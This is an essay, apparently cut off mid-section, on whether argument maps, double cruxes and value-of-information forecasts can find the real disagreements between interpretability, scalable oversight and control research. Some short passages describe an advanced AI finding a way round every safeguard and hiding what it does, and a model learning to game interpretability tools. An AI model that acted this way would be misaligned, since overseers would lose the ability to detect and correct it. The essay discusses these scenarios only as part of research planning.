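# Can argument maps find the real disagreements between AI alignment research agendas?

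## Argument maps, cruxes and three alignment research agendas

An argument map is a diagram of the reasoning for and against a claim. The claim goes in one box, usually at the top, and each reason or objection goes in another, with a line or arrow to the box it supports or opposes. Lawyers, logic teachers and intelligence analysts draw these maps mostly to check a single argument for gaps. A more ambitious use is to map a dispute between several parties and look for the point where they disagree.

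AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, and to limit the damage where that fails. Many of them agree that the problem is serious but disagree about what to work on first. Some study the inner workings of models, some look for ways to judge work that no person can check unaided, and some build safeguards around models they do not trust. The case for each programme is often only partly written down. Mapping these cases might identify the few premises on which the choice between programmes depends, or it might produce a large diagram of claims that nobody really disputed.

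### How a map is built

An advertisement for milk makes a convenient specimen. It carried a picture of a full glass and the words "Drink Milk" and "Lose Weight?", followed by a paragraph of nutritional claims, and Reed, Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, took it apart statement by statement. Set out as an indented list instead of boxes, their analysis runs roughly as follows:

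- Main claim: you should drink milk.
  - Reason: milk can support healthy weight loss. (Unstated: you want to lose weight.)
    - Reason: early research suggests that dieters who drink three glasses a day may lose more fat and keep more muscle.
    - Reason, in three parts: calcium helps the body burn fat; protein builds and keeps muscle; milk is the only drink that naturally combines the two in the right way.
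      - Reason for the last part: no other single food supplies more calcium to the American diet. (Unstated: a large supply of calcium is part of the right combination.)
  - Reason: milk does the body many other kinds of good.
  - Objection: milk may not belong in a healthy diet.
    - Reason, in two parts: milk can raise cholesterol; foods high in cholesterol may not belong in a healthy diet.

The main claim sits at the top. Johansson (2024), in *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis*, insists that a map should have exactly one main claim, which should not serve as a reason for anything else in the same tree. An analyst with several rival hypotheses should draw a separate tree for each. Otherwise the diagram mixes two arguments and loses the clarity it was meant to provide.

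The three statements about calcium, protein and milk's uniqueness are co-premises, which logicians call "linked". They support the claim above them only together, so if any one is false, that support fails. The research on dieters is a separate reason for the same claim and would still support it if the calcium argument failed. Deciding which statements depend on each other is probably the most consequential choice a mapper makes, because it determines which other parts of the argument fail when a statement turns out to be false.

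The unstated items are implicit premises that the argument needs. The assumption that the reader wants to lose weight appears nowhere in the advertisement, but without it the talk of fat and muscle gives no reason to drink anything. Reed and colleagues add such premises provisionally, because adding them requires interpretation and the author may object to the additions. The stated parts also leave room for judgement. Van Gelder (2015) writes in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that philosophers and others trained in analysing arguments can find it surprisingly hard to turn a short text into a faithful map.

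Objections come in two kinds that are easily confused. The cholesterol objection is a reason to reject the conclusion itself. If a critic instead pointed out that a dairy company had paid for the research on dieters, that would weaken the step from the research to the claim, but it wouldn't be evidence that milk fails to help. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater. His example of the second was an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp undermines the inference that the object is red because it looks red, but it is no reason to think the object is some other colour.

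### From Wigmore's charts to software

The logician Richard Whately drew an argument as a tree in an early nineteenth-century textbook, but the American law professor John Henry Wigmore was the first to make heavy use of the idea. He thought legal scholarship offered a great deal on which evidence a court may admit but very little on what to do with it afterwards. Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart Method*, describes the scheme Wigmore published in 1913, which used squares for testimony, triangles for attempts to explain a fact away and for replies to those attempts, and circles for everything else.

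One of Wigmore's sample charts covers the trial of a man named Umilian for the murder of a man named Jedrusik. One branch supports the claim that Umilian felt a murderous desire for revenge. Jedrusik had written to a priest, under a false name, that Umilian already had a family in the old country, and had nearly stopped his wedding. Wigmore also charted an objection to this motive, that the wedding did take place in the end, so the grudge should have faded. He then added the reply that the two men went on meeting every day, which must have kept the grudge alive. He wrote that a chart could show how a person reasoned from each piece of evidence to a verdict, but need not show what that person ought to believe.

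Wigmore's charts used arrows to join facts to facts, but had no place for a challenge to the arrow itself. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin added a place for such challenges in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his layout, data support a claim through a warrant, the general rule that justifies the step. For example, a man's birth in Bermuda supports the claim that he is British because of the law on nationality. Toulmin also left room for the warrant's backing, a qualifier such as "presumably", and exceptional conditions that would defeat the claim. People often leave warrants out when they argue, so modern maps commonly show them as implicit premises.

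Drawing argument maps by hand was slow, and every correction meant starting again. Software made them easier to draw and revise. In Araucaria, the program used to make the milk diagram, the user highlights statements in a text and then draws the inferences between them. From the late 1990s, van Gelder and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne taught with a program called Reason!Able, and later with its successor, Rationale.

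### Three senses of "formal"

Writers on argument use "formal" in at least three senses, so enthusiasts, who often recommend argument maps as a more formal way to argue, may be right in one sense and wrong in another.

In the weakest sense, a map is formal because it has a *drawn structure*, with rules about what goes in a box, what a line means, and when two premises share a line. Van Gelder suggests that maps appeal to people partly because they are only semiformal, somewhere between natural language and formal logic. The sentences in the boxes are ordinary English, and the layout does not settle whether the main claim is true, so two people could accept the milk map as a fair picture of the advertisement and still disagree about milk.

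A stronger sense adds *logical rules for which arguments survive attack*. The standard version dates from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, and Prakken sets out its definitions in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*. Dung's frameworks ignore the contents of arguments and contain only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments S defends an argument if each of its attackers is attacked by a member of S. S is admissible if no member attacks another and S defends all its members. The most cautious verdict is called the "grounded extension". When the number of arguments is finite, it can be found by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, adding whatever the accepted arguments defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add.

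*Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) gives a small medical example. A patient has high blood pressure. One argument favours diuretics and another favours beta-blockers, and each attacks the other because giving one treatment rules out the other. A third argument attacks the beta-blocker argument because the patient has emphysema. Nothing attacks the emphysema argument, so the procedure accepts it. This defeats the beta-blocker argument, which was the only one attacking the argument for diuretics, so the procedure accepts the argument for diuretics too and stops.

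Without the emphysema, the two remaining arguments attack each other, and the cautious definition yields the empty set. Dung's less cautious definitions allow two acceptable positions, one for each treatment, but give no ground for preferring either. Many real disagreements look like this. The rules can establish that both sides hold coherent positions, which is worth knowing, but they don't determine which position to choose. A bare framework of this kind also leaves out the premises inside each argument, so it can't identify the premise on which two people differ unless someone first adds the premises.

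The third sense adds *probabilities*. David Schum, a theorist of evidence, extended Wigmore's charts in this way in the 1990s. As Reed and colleagues describe his method, each step from evidence to conclusion rests on a generalisation, such as that events police officers report under oath have usually happened, and further evidence about the witness can strengthen or weaken that step. Adding probabilities can reveal a weakness that a drawing hides, because premises that are each likely can be much less likely to all be true. If someone gives each of the three co-premises about milk an 80% chance of being true, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

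The drawback is that somebody has to supply every number and say how the premises depend on one another. Johansson accepts that numbers may suit some boxes but warns that putting them on every box can mislead, depending on what the boxes contain. Value judgements are the obvious problem, because a map's main claim can be that something *should* happen, and it is hard to see what an 80% chance of such a claim would mean.

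### Cruxes and double cruxes

A map of an argument can be complete and still leave out who believes what, and how much any of it matters to them. The notion of a crux is meant to fill that gap. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, and the original public account is Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*. Suppose that one person believes a statement A and another believes that A is false. They should look for a second statement, B, that meets three conditions:

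- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false.
- The person who rejects A would come round to it on learning that B is true.

In Sabien's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms blur class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. Finding B counts as a success even before anyone has settled whether it is true, because the two people now agree that if B then A, and if not B then not A, and can look for evidence about B together. Read strictly, those conditionals mean that A and B are either both true or both false, but B is still useful because it is easier to check. Sabien wants B to be more concrete than A, and recommends going on to a C and a D until the search reaches something that research or an experiment could answer.

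Sabien allows that real disagreements are seldom so neat. Instead of a single crux, someone may have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. People may also differ in degree, one thinking a claim 60% likely and the other 90%. In a handbook chapter also called *Double Crux*, Sabien requires only that B have the potential to change either person's mind about A, and adds that the technique has had some preliminary success but no formal study. We can cover these cases by defining a crux as a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion or move it substantially. A double crux is then a crux for both sides that they currently answer differently.

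People can argue over a premise that isn't a crux for any of them. Suppose two flatmates, Priya and Tom, are both on a diet. Priya has read the milk advertisement and plans to drink three glasses a day, which Tom thinks is a waste of money. They spend half an hour arguing about whether milk is the only drink with that combination of calcium and protein, and Tom produces a carton of soya drink. This premise isn't a crux for either of them. Priya's plan rests on the research on dieters, so she would keep to it even if the soya drink turned out to be just as good. Tom thinks the research is worthless, and he would still think so if milk turned out to be unique.

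By contrast, the premise that Priya wants to lose weight is a crux for her, because she would give up the milk if she gave up the diet. But Tom does not doubt that premise, so it does not explain why they disagree. Their double crux is whether drinking three glasses of milk a day helps a dieter lose fat. Tom would start drinking milk if a good trial found that it did, and Priya would stop if the trial found that it did not.

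The map shows all three premises without distinguishing between them. It does show that the research and the calcium story support the same claim separately, which is a useful hint. But it doesn't show that Priya relies on one and hardly cares about the other, so somebody has to ask her. She may not volunteer this. Sabien remarks that a person who is arguing to win may bury the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time on the other ten.

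### Three research agendas

A research agenda is a programme of work and the argument, stated or not, for doing it before other work, so disputes between agendas are mostly about priority. Double crux was meant for disputes like these, among others. Dan, a colleague of Sabien's at CFAR, listed as one suitable case a disagreement about whether people do more good by working on a problem directly or by earning money and giving it away.

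*Interpretability* is the study of what a model is computing, based on its internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers. Its developers can inspect every number and still not know what any of them stands for. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace how one pattern gives rise to another, and test their guesses by altering a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. They hope to develop a check that does not rely on behaviour alone. Such a check might detect a problem in a model that training had led to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, which its test answers would not reveal.

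*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. Developers train models partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and those judgments become less reliable as the work gets harder. A reviewer who cannot follow a long proof or a large body of code will tend to reward whatever looks right. One proposed remedy is to have a second model criticize the first one's work. Another is to have two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If such methods work, people could keep training models towards what they want even after the models become more capable than the people who grade them.

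*Control* means putting safeguards around a model that are meant to hold even if the model's aims are bad. Control researchers generally limit the model's access, monitor its actions, refer doubtful ones to a person or a more trusted system, and test whether these safeguards would withstand a model that worked against them. Their fairly modest goal is to get useful work, including safety research, out of models whose aims nobody can yet vouch for.

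A laboratory can pursue all three agendas at once, but they compete for money and researchers' time. Under Johansson's rule, the claim that interpretability should come first and the claim that control should come first each need a separate tree, so finding what divides their supporters requires comparing the two trees.

There are three views on whether argument maps can find the real disagreements between these agendas. The first is that they can, because the cruxes become visible once people write out their premises and the links between them. The second is that a map can at best list candidate cruxes, and that only forecasts can determine which of them are cruxes, by estimating how much the answer to each question would reduce uncertainty about the conclusion (its "value of information"). The third is that the real disagreement is about things people leave unstated, so even a careful map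 of their stated premises will miss it.

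## The view that maps expose cruxes, and the maps of AI risk it produced

A researcher might write three pages on why interpretability should come before other safety work, assuming along the way that the tools for reading models will keep up as the models grow. Good prose can state that assumption in half a sentence or leave it unstated, and a reader who doubts it may reject the conclusion without being able to say why. People who favour mapping think this happens all the time. In a textbook chapter on teaching with maps, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder write that dense prose can give readers "an impressionistic sense of rigor", while anyone can see the faults of a badly built map.

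Drawing the argument makes the assumption hard to skip. One box holds the claim that the tools work on today's models, and another holds the claim that they will work on the models that matter. Seeing them apart makes it clear that the second doesn't follow from the first without another premise. Once that premise has its own box, two people can each mark whether they accept it. If that is all they disagree about, it is a good candidate for their double crux, and they can stop arguing about the rest.

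The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that real arguments almost never work this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, from May 2026, he uses the example of the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether lockdowns were bad until someone has estimated the size of the harm, weighed it against the benefits, and adopted some theory of what makes an outcome good. Someone who objects to lockdowns on civil rights grounds can ignore this calculation entirely. Mapmakers can keep adding circles for all this, but Alexander suspects that by then the method hinders them more than it helps.

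Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates, replied in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that the cascade of further questions is the map. Joyce argues that nobody can hold a thousand-claim argument in working memory, so people draw maps for the same reason that engineers draw schematics. The Society Library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence. It took about 8,000 hours, well over an hour per item, and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten added that conceding a point feels safer when two people can see the whole disagreement, because they can also see how much of it is left.

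But Joyce concedes more than the title suggests. Joyce accepts that people often disagree about frames rather than facts, and that no map will persuade someone who doesn't want to be persuaded. The intended users are people outside the argument, such as a mediator or a council member who has to vote tomorrow. That is a sensible purpose, but a map could serve onlookers very well without changing the minds of the supporters of two research agendas. Teachers report that students reason better after practicing with maps, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because a student with a short text is in a different position from an expert who has spent a decade working on one side. Attempts to map expert disputes about AI are a better test.

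### Can computers think?

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The political scientist Robert Horn wanted to show what had become of that prediction. Between 1992 and 1997 his team read more than 400 articles and books, and in 1998 they published the results as seven wall charts, each three feet by four. Yoshimi, who worked on the charts, reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that they contain 801 arguments from more than 380 authors, sorted into 77 regions with titles such as "Can Computers be Creative?"

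Horn (1998) explains the method in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*. Each box summarises one argument, and one of three links joins it to the next: "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as". Horn had eleven rules for what to include, and he left out arguments made only in newsgroups, online forums or emails because he thought such positions were still in development. He also left out tentative arguments because, he said, cartographers rarely draw a mountain that "may exist". These rules would have left a map of AI alignment nearly empty, since alignment researchers do much of their arguing on forums and in hedged language.

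The work did show that debates tend to drift off the question. Yoshimi describes a test of whether one argument responds to another, which is to turn the first into a question and check whether the second answers it. Suppose someone claims that a computer can think if it passes the Turing test, and an opponent replies that computers can't think because they can't be creative. The two conclusions clash, but the opponent hasn't said whether a computer that passes the test can think. By this standard, chains of relevant replies rarely got past a fourth round, after which people had usually moved on to something else.

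The charts were weaker as a way of finding cruxes. Each box held a whole argument, and Horn sometimes put its grounds and warrants in the same box to avoid a worse tangle of arrows, so a reader who wants to know which premise an opponent rejects has to work it out from the summary. Fitting everything on seven posters also meant squeezing the chains of replies together. Yoshimi admits that the structure of the debate, "a central gain of the visual format", was largely lost.

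Horn's evidence that the maps are useful comes from learners. A graduate student in philosophy told the team that the maps would have saved 500 hours in the first year of study. This is plausible, since Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, points out that the literature was scattered across several disciplines' journals and that few people could claim competence in all of it. Scholars who saw the charts tended to ask, "So, what's the answer?", which Horn had deliberately not supplied. Neither Horn nor Yoshimi mentions anyone who gave up a position on machine thought because of the charts. The charts were also poorly suited to detecting such changes. Horn did note when an author published a change of view, but Yoshimi argues that a map of this kind can omit concessions and retractions because they add no new argument.

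The charts cover the debate only up to the late 1990s, long before anyone could put these questions to a language model. They hold up better as a history of the debate. Open to Persuasion's *Can computers think?* (2007) calls them a masterpiece, and *Work on Robert Horn's "Great Debate" Map* describes how staff at the Open University later began rebuilding them in software.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

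In August 2019 the alignment researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a much smaller, more focused map to show which hypotheses lead people to favour one argument about AI risk, or one approach to alignment, over another. They therefore left out important premises that safety researchers seemed to agree on, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. They included a hypothesis only if it bore on the danger of AI systems working against people and someone had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. They said they had recognised these criteria only in hindsight. Their notes cover fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question.

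A map is more useful for finding cruxes when it leaves out undisputed premises, such as Priya's wish to lose weight in the milk example.

Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the hypotheses to other hypotheses, to scenarios and to research approaches. Cottier and Shah meant them as flows of evidence or "soft relations", not as logical implications. A "yes" makes the next box more plausible without proving it, and they told readers to check the reasoning written beside an arrow before following it. One path through their hypotheses runs like this:

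1. *Agentive AGI?* Here AGI means a system that at least matches people at almost every economically relevant mental task. Will the first one behave like a single agent that pursues its goals without limit? Suppose the answer is yes.
2. *Inconspicuous failure?* An agent of that kind might find a way round every safeguard and have a reason to hide what it was doing. People would then find it extremely hard to see a catastrophic failure coming. Again, yes.
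3. *(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment.* If people can't rely on noticing a failure in time to correct it, they will want something close to a guarantee before they run the system.

The authors associate this reasoning mostly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers worked on the mathematical foundations of agency. Someone who answers "no" at the first step might expect a broad collection of specialised AI services instead of one agent. That person has less reason to fear a single hidden failure and can more comfortably favour experiments, feedback and correcting course.

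On this account, "Agentive AGI?" is a crux between two styles of research. Cottier and Shah judge that it appears to be a strong one, but their diagram doesn't record who gives which answer, or how much anyone would change their position if they learned their answer was wrong.

The comments under the diagram are at least as informative as the diagram. One reader asked why an arrow ran from agentive AI to a scenario in which AI systems outcompete people economically, and suggested pointing it at a different box. One of the authors replied that a few months had passed and "I can't be certain of the original reason", then suggested that systems with goals of their own would compete harder with people. The author saw some merit in the reader's alternative, but thought the connection too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". So a missing arrow might mean that two ideas are unrelated, or that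 the authors ran out of room. This is a serious fault in a diagram meant to expose reasoning, though a sentence explaining each arrow would have largely fixed it.

A second reader noticed that all the hypotheses were technical. The map left out whether AI developers would be careful by default, which affects how far people would trust a plan to correct course along the way. Shah, one of the two mapmakers, had said publicly that he expected developers to fix safety problems properly, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The reader's impression was that many people at MIRI expected superficial patches. The author who replied agreed that the question seemed "a real crux".

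The same reader pointed out that timelines were not mentioned. People who think AGI is close might work on existing machine learning methods simply because foundational research would take too long, whatever they think about agents. The author replied that they had chosen the scope based partly on importance and partly on personal interest.

Those replies concede points about the map, but nobody in the discussion reports changing research agenda because of it. In October 2021, a reader who had used the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies began rebuilding it in software for belief networks. The reader found arrows that seemed to be missing and asked whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's "live models or active plans".

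Parts of the 2019 map are out of date. At the time, the hypothesis "ML scales to AGI?" helped separate people who did safety work on machine learning from people who thought AGI would need new ideas. Interpretability, scalable oversight and control all start from large trained networks, so the hypothesis doesn't distinguish their supporters from one another. The choice between one unbounded agent and a collection of narrow services has also blurred, now that companies train general-purpose models and customers run thousands of agents on them. The worry about inconspicuous failure remains much more relevant, and much of the case for control rests on it.

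### Modeling Transformative AI Risks

Cottier then joined a larger project to extend and quantify the diagram. David Manheim (2021) introduced the project that July in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the first of eight posts by its members. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and many of the contributors were volunteers.

The team built its model in Analytica, a commercial decision-modeling program, and divided it into modules. Some cover inputs, such as progress in hardware and neuroscience, and what human evolution might suggest about intelligence in general. These feed modules on the routes to high-level machine intelligence (the team's term for machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work), on how suddenly it might arrive, and on whether training could produce systems with goals of their own.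 The last modules cover safety research and how things could go wrong. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), follows roughly the same order.

An arrow had a more exact meaning here than in the 2019 diagram. It meant that learning about the first box should change the probability of the second, whether or not one causes the other. For example, if advanced AI turns out to be an agent, it is more likely to try to improve itself or design a successor. If it can do so, very fast progress becomes more likely, which affects the chance of catastrophe. If someone supplied a probability for every box, the software could draw values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times and count how often catastrophe followed. Users could also replace an expert's estimate with their own and see whether the result changed, which would come close to identifying the cruxes.

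Cottier's post on safety agendas is the part that bears most directly on the choice between them. He describes it as much more of a work in progress than the rest, covering three approaches, "or perhaps two and a half". The fullest treatment went to *iterated distillation and amplification*, a form of scalable oversight. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, developers train a new model to give those answers directly, and the cycle repeats with the better model. In the team's model this works only if all of the following hold:

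- The research is ready before high-level machine intelligence arrives.
- Training such a system isn't prohibitively expensive.
- The system is competitive with its rivals when it runs.
- The method keeps working up to any level of capability.
- Any model that did perfectly by the training objective would at least be trying to do what its overseers intend.

These are co-premises, and setting them out like this is how maps are supposed to help, according to the mapping view. The team also recorded that it had no good way to show partial success, or insights from one agenda that help another. Either could be a good reason to fund the work.

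Interpretability, which the team called transparency, gave more trouble. Cottier collected reasons to expect it to help. Developers might recognise a dangerous system and get a second chance, or a supervisor might judge how a model reached an answer as well as the answer itself. He then listed possible cruxes:

- Do the tools make progress on what it even means to understand a model, given that a model might learn to game them?
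- Could they make flaws harder to detect?
- Will they keep up with more capable systems?
- Will they suit whatever kind of system high-level machine intelligence turns out to be?

His example for the last was that findings about vision models might not carry over to language models. Researchers now study language models directly, but the same worry applies to whatever comes next. The structure of the team's model included none of these as cruxes for interpretability. The team had given each agenda its own path to success, but interpretability is useful mainly as a component of other methods. The model had no module for control in the present sense.

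Cottier, one of the mapmakers, closed by asking researchers to name the cruxes for their own agendas. One who worked on the safety of brain-like AI answered that the work matters mainly if people build AGI by copying the brain's learning algorithms. That looks like a textbook crux, but the researcher doubted that their opinions about how likely it was were "very decision-relevant", since the field could prepare for brain-like AI and other kinds at once. A respondent, probably Cottier, conceded that an agenda need not rest on likelier assumptions than its rivals if there are resources for several. This is the clearest case of someone conceding a substantive point in the discussion of any of these maps.

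### One agenda, four arguments

The team searched hardest for a crux in the dispute over MIRI's programme on *highly reliable agent designs* (HRAD), which tries to work out in theory how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. Some safety researchers thought this work essential, and others doubted that it would help. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, set out to summarise the dispute for the model and found that it was "not even clear what the disagreement is about". Rice responded by describing several "worlds", each with its own objections, cruxes and argument for the research.

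Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, later separated four arguments for this research. The most modest is that it produces some useful understanding, whether or not it is more useful than other work. The second is that researchers must become less confused about agency before they can align advanced AI at all. The third is that they need a theory precise enough to build at least one AI system that people properly understand. The fourth is that they need a theory that can predict the behaviour of *any* AI system, including one that somebody else built by opaque methods. A critic could refute the fourth without refuting the second. According to Rice and Manheim, supporters had sometimes used more than one of these arguments or left it unclear which they meant.

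This is probably the best result that mapping has produced in the field. People had been arguing for and against "HRAD" as if it had one justification, and careful analysis found four. The discussion of Rice's post still ended without a consensus, and the team put a simpler placeholder in the model. Much of the analysis depended on a distinction between precise and imprecise theories, and Manheim rejected a key part of that distinction in the comments. When he and Rice later published together, they kept a version of it.

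"Realism about rationality" had been an obvious candidate for the crux. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, gave this name in 2018 to the view that intelligence is more like momentum, which physics can define exactly, than like fitness in biology. If that view is right, an exact theory of agency sounds achievable. Rice filed the topic on a personal wiki as *Something like realism about rationality*, because people disagreed even about what the disagreement was. One reviewer of Ngo's essay wrote that realism wasn't their crux, and that anyone who thought it was their own crux was probably mistaken. Even thoroughly rejecting realism would not have changed this reviewer's view of MIRI-style research very much. Ngo later said that he had changed his position dramatically and now accepted something very close to the view he had named, though there is no sign that a map influenced the change.

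### The missing probabilities

The team made less progress on gathering experts' estimates than on the diagrams. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the eight posts, Manheim explains that the team first had to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same words. Researchers who define "mesa-optimizers" (roughly, trained systems that pursue goals of their own) differently will answer different questions when asked whether they will emerge. People who have never worried about the problem may be unable to answer, which biases the sample towards those who have.

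The team therefore began with a card-sorting exercise borrowed from anthropology. Participants group terms from AI safety and explain their choices as they go, and the researchers compare the groupings to see differences in how people understand the field. At the time of the post, team members had tried this on one another but not yet on outside experts, and they could summarise the results only through long written discussion. They had also hoped that comments on the posts would serve as a kind of expert consultation. The Alignment Forum's index lists 26 comments across the eight posts, with 19 of them on two posts and none on the post about elicitation.

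The 2022 summary report says that the initial implementation *can* incorporate probability estimates, which describes only what the software could do. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis on using language models to extract such models automatically, says the project gathered numbers through structured expert interviews. Manheim's own account from 2021 is better evidence. The thesis chapter is also imprecise with figures elsewhere. It lists six probabilities from another risk model that multiply to about 6.4% but gives the total as 5%. Its estimate that each formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time is at least plausible, as is its claim that a finished model was hard to update. Editing the full MTAIR model also required an expensive Analytica licence.

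Some later maps have been much simpler. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that lines up related claims from fourteen sources. It has no arrows or probabilities, and AI Impacts warns that the matches are inexact. Other researchers still build quantitative models, but use them to estimate the harm that AI might do, for instance through cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is one example. Jakub Krys, who has worked on such models, reports that his team did hold workshops with outside experts, and found it better to ask them many narrow questions than a single broad one. The experts were estimating risk, though, and were not asked which safety research should come first.

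## The view that a crux must be measured by forecasts

The MTAIR team drew its diagrams first and left the experts' probabilities for later, and it made much less progress on the probabilities. People who favour forecasting would start with them. A researcher who says "I'd drop this agenda if the tools stopped working on larger models" is predicting their own reaction, and people can get that wrong as easily as any other prediction. The researcher also hasn't said how likely the tools are to stop working. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, finding out will almost certainly not lead them to drop the agenda.

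On this view, a crux should be a question that events will settle by a known date, in terms both sides accept beforehand. Each person gives a probability for the conclusion, for the crux, and for the conclusion if the crux comes true. These three probabilities determine how much the answer should change each person's confidence in the conclusion, which may differ from what they would have guessed.

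The fullest test of the idea is a project on AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran in spring 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results at length. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

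### Value of information

The *value of information* (VOI) of a crux is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the conclusion:

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

- p is the probability the person now gives to the conclusion.
- q is the probability they give to the crux coming out "yes".
- p₁ is the probability they would give to the conclusion after a "yes".
- p₀ is the probability they would give to it after a "no".
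- H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose probability is x, a standard measure of uncertainty: H(x) = −x·log₂(x) − (1 − x)·log₂(1 − x). It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) states the formula this way and uses it to grade questions that language models write. Rosenberg and colleagues reach the same quantity using the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. VOI is then the improvement in score that a person expects from learning the answer.

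The four probabilities constrain one another. A consistent person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, so p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀. The Institute asked its participants for p, q and p₁ and calculated p₀ from those.

To illustrate a good crux, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance of some piece of good news by 2030. With the news, their estimate would fall to 6.2%, and without it they would go up to 29.7%. The calculation runs as follows:

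- Uncertainty now: H(0.25) = 0.811 bits.
- Uncertainty after a "yes": H(0.062) = 0.335 bits.
- Uncertainty after a "no": H(0.297) = 0.878 bits.
- Expected uncertainty afterwards: 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits.
- VOI: 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042 bits.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits of uncertainty, and this question's VOI is about 5% of that. The more likely answer, "no", would leave the person slightly less certain than before. VOI averages over both answers, so the gain here comes entirely from the less likely answer, "yes".

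Their matching sceptic starts at 1% and also gives the crux a 20% chance, but would go to 3.37% after a "yes" and 0.41% after a "no". That removes about 0.0075 of 0.081 bits, or 9% of full knowledge. This shift of two or three percentage points counts for more than the worried person's swing of over twenty because the score is logarithmic. Rosenberg and colleagues chose it because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a change from 15% to 18%. (They use base-10 logarithms, so their raw figures are smaller than these, but the percentages are the same.) Comparisons between the two camps therefore depend on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic or Brier score, which forecasters also use, the worried person's question would still be worth about 5% of full knowledge, but the sceptic's only 1.4%.

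A question can also have no value. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data accompanying the study, a participant with the alias Eve puts the risk at 3% and the chance of a certain wave of AI-driven cyberattacks at 15%. Eve's estimate of the risk would still be 3% if the attacks happened, so the question's VOI is zero. An argument map might well have included a separate box for the cyberattacks.

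### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person, while a double crux concerns two. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much learning the answer is expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts. To measure the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much each person would gain in score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, and add the two gains together. For forecasts a and b this works out as:

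D(a, b) = (a − b) × log[odds of a ÷ odds of b]

The odds of a are a ÷ (1 − a). VOD is the gap now minus the expected gap once the answer is in:

VOD = D(a, b) − r·D(a₁, b₁) − (1 − r)·D(a₀, b₀)

The subscripts mean the same as before. The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so r is a compromise between their probabilities, the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should end up closer together on average, and a negative one means further apart.

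In an example from the report, Alice puts the chance of AI doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%. Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming, and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. If AGI came, both would put the chance of doom at 60%. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%. Their gap is now 1.28, and it would fall to 0 if AGI came and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50%, so the VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of their disagreement.

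It matters that Alice and Bob expect different answers. If two consistent people gave the crux the same probability, its VOD could never be above zero, however strongly the answer would move them. Each person's average future forecast equals their present one, so when they agree on the crux's probability, they can't expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink. The formula therefore agrees with the double-crux condition that the two people must disagree about B as well as about A.

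### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Institute had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert there put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants did not know the arguments well.

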